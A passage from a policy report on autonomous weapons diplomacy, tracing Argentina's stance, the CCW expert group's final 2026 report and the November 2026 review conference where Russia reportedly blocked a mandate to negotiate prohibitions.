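Brazil, Mexico, Panama and Peru played leading roles in what followed. Argentina is the government most worth checking for a departure from the regional position, because it was less visible and defended the CCW as the right forum in November 2024.

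Argentina had been part of the regional effort. It attended the Costa Rican conference, and the United Nations report of July 2024 lists it with Brazil, Costa Rica, Cuba, Mexico, Spain and others under a single joint reply. Argentina also named autonomous weapons among the new technologies that affect international security in a disarmament statement of April 2025.

Argentina is not listed among the speakers at the New York consultations in May 2025. It also did not sponsor that October's draft resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Sistemas de armas autónomos letales* (2025). The 21 sponsors included Brazil, Costa Rica, Cuba, Guatemala, Mexico and Venezuela.

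These absences do not show opposition to the draft. Panama and Peru did not sponsor it either, and both pushed for negotiations a year later. A government can also prefer to work within the CCW and still want a treaty there. A vote against the resolution or an objection to a negotiating mandate would be evidence of a break, but neither is established for Argentina or any other government in the region.

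### The expert group's last report

The group's mandate ended with the session that began on 31 August 2026. Shortly before the session, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the rolling text, 66 of them parties to the convention. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) put the number at 76 by the end of the session, including 70 parties, a majority of the convention's parties.

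The experts adopted their report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September, a few hours after the scheduled end. It characterises the weapons, affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply. The 2019 report had left out the phrase "human control".

The price was high. Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on cuts to widely supported provisions. According to Human Rights Watch, the final version:

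- omits design and development;
- refers only to the law of armed conflict, where the draft had covered all international law;
- drops ethical considerations;
- no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability.

The second cut is a particular problem for Latin America and the Caribbean because much of the armed violence that SEHLAC works on there involves police and criminal groups outside any armed conflict, where human rights law is the main restraint. The Belén Communiqué had deliberately included human rights law. Human Rights Watch still considered the report a sufficient basis for negotiations and asked the review conference to begin them.

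### The review conference

Two proposals for a mandate followed in October, both with Latin American states in prominent roles. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) described one from Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. The proposal provided for 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by that year's annual meeting. It contained no specific prohibitions and would have let negotiators start from the experts' elements.

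The other came from Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair the conference's committee on the subject. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Schialer offered a slower timetable, with 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by the end. The extra year was presumably meant to make the plan easier for reluctant states to accept.

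The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia's procedural objections blocked adoption of the agenda on the first day, according to La Nación's *La ONU busca frenar los “robots asesinos”, pero Rusia bloquea el debate* (2026). ABC Color's *Casi un centenar de países muestran su apoyo a un tratado* (2026), citing the news agency EFE, reports that observers had counted 98 countries in favour of a treaty by 19 November.

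*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the bargaining. Løvold plainly favours a treaty, and his publisher, Lex International, speaks at the talks as an observer. Much of the bargaining took place behind closed doors, and he marks parts of his account as hearsay.

A clear majority had backed the 2028 plan early in the week. By Thursday evening, square brackets, which mark disputed text, surrounded all its operative parts. One alternative replaced "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and another replaced "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, intended mainly to specify and codify existing law. Supporters of a treaty then also gave up the protocol and accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.

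At about two on Saturday morning, the draft mandate on the screen was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By 3:30 both phrases were gone, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

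Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, likewise reported that the convention's 128 parties could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The evidence that Russia prevented such a mandate is stronger than the evidence that the United States did. Løvold holds both responsible for weakening the text during the week, but the specific objections he reports from the last night came from Russia.

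The decision goes slightly further than the old mandate, which covered only "elements of an instrument", because the experts can now work on the instrument itself. The instrument's legal status is still open, and a later CCW meeting would have to agree by consensus before it could become a binding protocol. Løvold concluded that states serious about the problem would have to pursue it elsewhere, as Docherty and Wareham had urged after the conference in Costa Rica.
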